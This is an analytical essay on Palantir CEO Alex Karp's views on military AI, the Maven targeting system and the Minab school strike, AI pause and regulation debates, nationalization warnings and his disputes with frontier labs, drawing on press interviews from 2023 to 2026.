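The Pentagon used Claude mainly through Palantir. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, alleged that Palantir had reported Anthropic for asking whether the military had used its models in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic disputed this and said it had discussed only routine technical matters with Palantir. Karp told Fortune on 12 March that "it's our stack that runs the LLMs," but would not describe his conversations with the Pentagon and Anthropic.

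Karp supported tighter limits on AI use at home than abroad. Mathews (2026), in *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says there was ‘never a sense’*, reported that he was "totally in favor" of limits on how domestic agencies use AI and suggested that Silicon Valley form a consortium to impose them on itself. But he supported "wide license" for the Pentagon because its AI would be used against people trying to kill American soldiers. He said he would favour "very heavy" legal constraints if China, Russia and Iran were not going to build such systems.

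Karp and Amodei wanted something similar on surveillance. Karp said the Pentagon had no plans to use the products inside the United States, and that its terms concerned only foreigners in war. If so, a written ban would hardly have restricted the Pentagon, and Karp did not explain why it had refused one. His proposal is weaker than Anthropic's contract, since a company can leave a consortium. It would also have to cover Palantir's work for US Immigration and Customs Enforcement. In 2025 the agency gave Palantir $30 million, without competitive bidding, to build a platform that identifies noncitizens and tracks deportations.

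Karp did not answer Amodei's objection that AI models are not reliable enough to control autonomous weapons. His point that China will build such weapons is a reason to want good ones, but it does not make an unreliable model safe to put in charge of a weapon. If the model failed, nearby soldiers would be among the first to suffer.

Karp's case is better on who should decide. A commander cannot rely on a supplier who might withdraw a tool in the middle of a war, and voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic. The appeals court's majority shared the worry about withdrawal. But a limit agreed in advance, in a contract the Pentagon is free to reject, is different from a veto over operations. The Pentagon could have bought from someone else, and Amodei offered to help it switch.

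### Precision, law and the war on Iran

Karp also claims that software like his makes war more precise and so more lawful. At the New York Times DealBook Summit on 3 December 2025, he discussed US strikes on boats in the Caribbean that the Trump administration accused of carrying drugs. Many lawyers considered the strikes illegal. Karp said that the more constitutional and precise people wanted the strikes to be, the more they would need his product.

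Good software might confirm that a missile will hit the right boat, but it cannot determine whether the law allows anyone to attack the people on board. Karp's point about precision is stronger in an ordinary war, where armies may attack soldiers but must try to spare civilians, and better information helps them tell the two apart.

*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in the war on Iran, which the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026. In March the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", a status meant to secure its long-term funding.

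On the first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The US military has not officially accepted responsibility, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). But officials involved in an internal Pentagon review told Bloomberg that it was an American strike, and that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI had contributed.

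The Pentagon had still not released that review by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), so its findings are known only through the press. Some headlines greatly overstated AI's role in those findings. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) and *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, from the French site Developpez.com, both single out AI, although each article lists it as one cause among several. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

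Palantir's denial and the reported findings could both be true. Software can work as designed and still present a school as a military site if its records are years old. Karp told the Senate in 2023 that a model is only as good as the data around it. According to the reported findings, officers also relied on the system for checks that analysts used to spend hours on, after the Pentagon had cut the staff responsible for protecting civilians. A person still made the final decision, according to Amodei, whose Claude models reportedly ran inside Maven at the time. So neither Anthropic's ban on fully autonomous weapons nor the human oversight Karp recommends would have prevented the strike.

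One terrible error does not show that Maven made the war less precise, because analysts working by hand from the same old images might have made the same mistake. To judge Karp's claim, outsiders would need to know how often strikes harmed civilians with Maven and without it, but the Pentagon has published no such comparison. They would also need to know the number of strikes, because if the software halves the errors per strike but lets an army carry out four times as many, twice as many strikes will go wrong.

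US Central Command, which ran the campaign, has since tightened its targeting procedures and now uses more AI to verify intelligence. This fits Karp's view that better software is the remedy for bad data. The changes do less to meet the standard he set in The Hague, that companies should be able to explain and verify how their technology was used. If Maven keeps the kind of audit trail he advertises, the Pentagon can look up which records the officers saw before the Minab strike, how old those records were and who approved the target, but the public cannot.

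## Does he want AI development paused or regulated?

Karp opposes a pause while the United States has adversaries, though he has said he would favour one if it had none. He says he wants some regulation, but he has described very little of it. In 2026 he talked more about the danger that the government will take over AI companies and about how the frontier labs treat their customers.

### The case against a pause

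In April 2023, a month after the open letter, Karp told Wright that if the West had no enemies he would be "the first person arguing for a pause", and might even try to stop people building the technology. He agreed with the signatories that AI able to compete with humans might pose profound risks. But he said "We cannot afford to disarm", arguing that language models are much harder to build and use under authoritarian governments, and that the West would give up this advantage if its developers stopped even for a while.

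He was ruder that June on BBC radio, where he said many of the people asking for a pause wanted one "because they have no product", as quoted by CNBC and reposted by Newsio (2023). The BBC's *Stay ahead in AI race, tech boss urges West* reported him as making the stronger claim that *only* such people wanted a pause. The criticism fit Elon Musk, who was setting up his own AI company at the time. It fit academics like Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell less well, because they had no product but also no sales to protect. Karp made a better argument in that interview about other countries: "It's not like if we slow down, the AI race will stop."

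He has kept to this position since. "My general bias on AI is it is dangerous," he told CNBC in June 2025, adding that "either we win or China will win", according to NBC News Clone's *Palantir CEO Karp says AI is dangerous*. That November he said the country would have to accept a lot of danger to stay ahead, according to the headline of Axios' *U.S. must "absorb a lot of risk" in AI race* (2025). In an interview summarised in Axios' *Alex Karp unplugged* (2025), he was relaxed about technology moguls who build bunkers, saying they have "the same fears you do" and "just have more money".

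In a later version of his 2023 line, Karp said that without adversaries he would be "very in favor of pausing this technology completely", but this remark is harder to date. gentic.news' *Palantir CEO's Stark Warning* (2026), a machine-written article, places it in March 2026 but cites a post on X from May 2025. Karp did make a similar case on CNBC that March. Particle.news' *Palantir’s Karp Defends Risky AI, Touts Battlefield Role, Predicts Political Power Shift*, an unsigned summary, reports that he called AI dangerous to society and justified building it on national security grounds.

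His argument holds only if America's rivals are willing to continue if the West stops, a lead in AI decides who wins in business and war, and losing that lead is worse than the risks of racing.

Rivals probably would carry on if only Western companies stopped. But if authoritarian countries really struggle to build language models, as Karp told Wright, the West could have stopped for six months and still been ahead. By the summer of 2026, his claim about authoritarian countries looked doubtful. Axios reported that Microsoft was considering a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and that the American start-up Cursor had built its latest model on one from Moonshot AI, another Chinese lab. This weakens one of Karp's reasons but supports his conclusion, since the West would give up more by pausing when its competitors are close behind.

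He is less consistent about how much a lead in models matters. On CNBC in June 2026 he said of language models that "the implementation is where the value is", at least for the next seven years. If so, an army that uses last year's models well should beat one that uses this year's models badly, and a halt in training new ones would do little to weaken the West on the battlefield for some time. Karp also calls the models crucial, so he would presumably answer that an army needs both good models and good implementation.

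Karp has said least about how the harms of pausing compare with the harms of continuing. "Either we win or China will win" leaves out the outcome that many supporters of a pause fear most, in which developers lose control of a system and both countries suffer. People who think that outcome is likely have little reason to want their country to build such a system first. Karp did not say in any of these interviews how likely he thought it was, or how much risk would be too much.

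A pause that China also observed, with inspections to prove it, would meet much of Karp's objection. He came closest to addressing this in the interview with Wright, where he said it would be "impossible for China, Russia and America to coordinate effectively" because they do not share economic or political interests. He was talking about world politics in general, not an AI treaty. The history of arms control is evidence against his claim. The United States and the Soviet Union had opposed interests on almost everything, but neither wanted a nuclear war, so they limited their missiles and eventually let each other's inspectors in.

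To verify a halt in AI development, inspectors would have to find the data centres used to train frontier models and establish what their chips were doing. These data centres are difficult to hide because they are huge and full of specialised chips, but Karp could reasonably doubt that China would let inspectors check how the chips were being used. The objection that nobody could enforce a deal would be more serious than the one he made.

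### What kind of regulation?

Karp came closest to a general position on regulation in an interview on 27 July 2026, reported in Fox Business' *Palantir CEO warns US against Europe's AI regulation path*. "We have a template for what doesn't work. It's called Europe," he said. He also opposed having no rules at all: "Obviously, I'm not in favor of that." He had no doubt that the United States would end up regulating AI. He cared about who did it, whether they understood the technology, and whether the rules let America win.

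His criticism of Europe has changed from a technical objection to a complaint about market access. In 2023 he told Wright that the European Union's planned rules might make it harder for separate networks to exchange information, and so harder to check an AI system's analysis. Three years later he told Fox Business that Europe was looking for ways "to keep companies like Palantir out". European governments may have reasons for avoiding an American supplier that are unrelated to AI regulation.

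The Trump administration was then weighing what to do about open-weight models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had raised concerns that Chinese developers might have built theirs with technology from American labs. Palantir urged the government not to ban such models. The Fox Business headline attributes this request to Karp, but the article attributes it to the company. On air, Karp argued that open-weight models were the best choice for his customers and sometimes outperformed frontier models, and said he had nothing against closed ones.

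His view fits Palantir's interests, since its sovereign AI business depends on these models. He did not address the main safety objection, that nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release and users can remove its safeguards. He also did not say whether he would accept a ban limited to Chinese models, which would leave his customers with American ones.

In the remarks that Fox Business published, Karp named no regulator, law or test. He did not say whether a developer should need permission to release a model, or who should pay when one causes harm. Rules that let America "win" could be strict or require almost nothing. In 2023 he preferred separate rules for each field, but that does not answer the hardest question of 2026, which was what to do about general-purpose models that do not belong to any one field.

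### The nationalization warning

At the American Dynamism Summit in March 2026, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, Karp said that if AI companies took away "everyone's white-collar job" and turned their backs on the military, the result would be "nationalization of our technology". He used a slur for anyone in Silicon Valley who failed to see this, and it got most of the attention. Gioino (2026), in *Palantir CEO’s rant about the Anthropic-Pentagon feud threatening his company*, also reported that he feared a "horseshoe effect", in which left and right would agree only on taking over the industry.

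On CNBC on 12 March, Karp said AI would weaken "humanities-trained, largely Democratic voters", many of them women, and strengthen working-class men with vocational training, according to Gizmodo's *Palantir CEO Insists He Doesn’t Support Regime Change Wars*. He thought people who had lost good jobs would need a reason to support the technology. His reason was that it strengthened the military, which seems unlikely to satisfy someone who is out of work.

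In early June, Karp told TBPN, a technology talk show that OpenAI had recently bought, that executives who boast about AI job cuts might as well "sign up for the Bernie Sanders manifesto" (Fore, 2026, *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says executives who brag about their AI cuts*). Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, had proposed a one-time 50 per cent tax on AI companies' stock, which would make the public a part-owner.

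On CNBC on 10 June, Karp forecast that the left would soon find Sanders's half too little. According to a machine-generated transcript, *Alex Karp* (2026), he also said he had spent six months telling people that "nationalization is coming". The headline on Constantin's article is therefore closer to his words than the forecast alone suggests. But he did not say "full", as the headline does, and he added "if we keep going", so he was describing where the country would end up if the industry did not change course. In the same interview he played down mass job losses and expected mass retraining instead, which makes the backlash he predicted in March somewhat less likely.

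All this was a warning, and he has never presented public ownership as a good idea. In September he said that handing the government half of an AI company would make its value collapse. He also opposed a wealth tax, saying it "kills entrepreneurship". Yet he shares part of the grievance behind both proposals. He said "you can't have a revolution where I become 50 times wealthier" while everyone else gains 10 per cent. In June he had suggested retraining, a common purpose and more honesty about the problem, none of which changes who owns the companies that gain the most.

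He was right that the idea had supporters outside the left. Constantin reported that Trump talked in June about a "partnership with the American public" and planned to discuss some form of public ownership with AI companies, while Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks warned conservatives that a later Democratic administration could turn their AI rules against them. A public stake would still give the government much less control than running the labs. Karp's warning was also useful to him in March, because he was in effect telling the labs to give the Pentagon what it wanted or risk losing their companies.

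### The attack on the frontier labs

On 1 July Karp returned to CNBC to discuss Palantir's deal with Nvidia and spent most of the interview attacking AI labs. They charge by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. Karp asked why they didn't instead promise a customer a billion dollars and take 30 per cent, if their products were as valuable as they claimed. His argument is weaker than it sounds, because many valuable things, including electricity, are sold by the unit.

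His more serious charge was about data. He said companies feared that a lab would learn how they worked and then compete with them or pass the knowledge on. He called this knowledge their "alpha", an investor's word for an edge over the market. According to the transcript published as *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says 'something has gone completely wrong'* (2026), he admitted he was profiting from the discontent but claimed to be "the voice of American business". He said many of these companies did not want to complain in public, so viewers had to rely on his account.

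Farrell (2026), in *Palantir CEO Alex Karp doesn’t hold back in interview*, wrote that Karp appeared to go into "meltdown mode". Sacks thought he was saying something "extremely insightful". Axios found some support for his point about prices, since the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase had kept its AI costs flat by using Chinese open-weight models. But companies that switch to cheaper models are evidently getting something out of AI, so the trend does not support his claim that customers get "no value".

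Karp also accused the labs of "irresponsibly" overselling their models by calling them dangerous for everyone. The White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to limit or delay the release of their most powerful models, and some developers blamed Amodei's warnings for this. Karp had called AI dangerous himself, so he can hardly object to the warnings as such. He seems angry that a lab would sell a model widely while restricting how the Pentagon uses it.

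### September 2026

On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown at the leading AI companies, arguing that safety work needed time to catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk backed the call. Trump rejected it two days later (PBS News, *Trump pushes back as AI leaders fuel calls*, 2026). Karp could no longer say that people who wanted a slowdown had no product, because some of them now ran the leading labs.

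Sara Eisen of CNBC asked Karp on 17 September where he stood on the week's safety warnings. He began with Palantir's experience in military AI, said there were "different kinds of safety issues", and moved on to his customers' data. He said customers were "livid" at the thought of paying a lab and then finding that a competitor had their methods.

Karp then made the condom analogy that drew headlines. He attributed it to a customer, possibly invented, whom he called the "least vulgar" of those he deals with. Tech Times UK, however, introduced the exchange as an attack on "sweeping safety demands".

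Another remark is more ambiguous. Karp said "the view that I believe they have" is that "these businesses have to be nationalized", because otherwise all his clients would sue. Tech Times UK took "they" to mean the companies that buy AI. Novak (2026), in *Palantir CEO Says AI Apocalypse Hype Is Mostly About Dodging Liability*, took it to mean the labs, and the article's longer quotations support this reading. Karp went on to say that the only way to deal with such liability was to tell the government, "Nationalize us, please."

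By September, Karp had changed his explanation of why people call for restraint. In 2023 his explanation was that they had nothing to sell. Now it was that they had sold something so risky that they needed the state to protect them from lawsuits. He offered no evidence that any lab wanted this, saying only that people in business often "don't say what they want". Nationalization is also not the only way to limit liability. In 1957, Congress capped what nuclear power companies would have to pay after an accident and left the plants in private hands. Karp also doubted that the labs would ever file to go public, but Anthropic published its prospectus less than six weeks later.

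His worry about data is better supported. Novak pointed to OpenAI's announcement that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Mathematicians working on the problem believed the company had used material they had uploaded to its coding tool. OpenAI denied using their work directly but could not rule out that their data had improved the model.

Like Karp, analysts and former government evaluators questioned the labs' motives. They said Anthropic and OpenAI appeared to be courting the public and trying to set the terms of their own oversight, according to PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). But a company's warning can be true even if its reasons for giving it are selfish. The day before Karp's interview, OpenAI had disclosed six cases of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by its models in the previous six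 months.

His one comment about safety in the ordinary sense was that a company that discloses a danger should explain what it is doing about it, and that if it is doing nothing, "you're not being responsible". That is a fair demand, and slowing down would be one way to meet it. He doesn't say in either account of the interview whether he would support that.

### After the midterm elections

Politico published its interview with Karp on 11 November, after the Democrats' victory. According to *Eyes roll as 'anti-woke' CEO 'backpedals' on Trump to declare himself Dem* (Hilden, 2026), he called the result a "referendum" on "economic justice" and said the Democrats had "absolutely" corrected enough to win back his support in 2028. He also said that Trump's approach to immigration, which Palantir's software had supported, "kinda went too far". *Tech CEOs Bow Down to Their Democratic Overlords*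 (Tangermann, 2026) notes that he used the word "progressive" eight times and applied it to all of Palantir's products.

Critics called this opportunism. Zhang (2026), in *Alex Karp Says Palantir Is “Progressive” Now, Months After Fascist Manifesto*, recalled that Karp had given $1 million to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump fund, in 2024. Axios' *How Palantir's Alex Karp went full MAGA* (2025) reported that, a year before the midterms, he had told a biographer that the Democrats' side was "totally irresponsible". Karp answered that he had been a Democrat his whole life and gave equally to both parties, but he would not disclose the details that might prove it.

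Karp had called himself a progressive before. In 2023 he told Wright he was "an economic progressive" who wished America's health system served the poor as well as Britain's did, and five months before the elections he called himself a "card-carrying progressive" on CNBC. But the way he talked about the two parties changed when the Democrats were about to gain the power to investigate Palantir. Politico reported that the company had hired Jon Tester to advise it ahead of possible congressional investigations.

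Karp said little about AI policy beyond economic justice. Tangermann expected the new Congress to consider slowing AI development and halting data centre construction, but Karp mentions neither in the remarks that Tangermann, Hilden and Bellack quoted from the interview.
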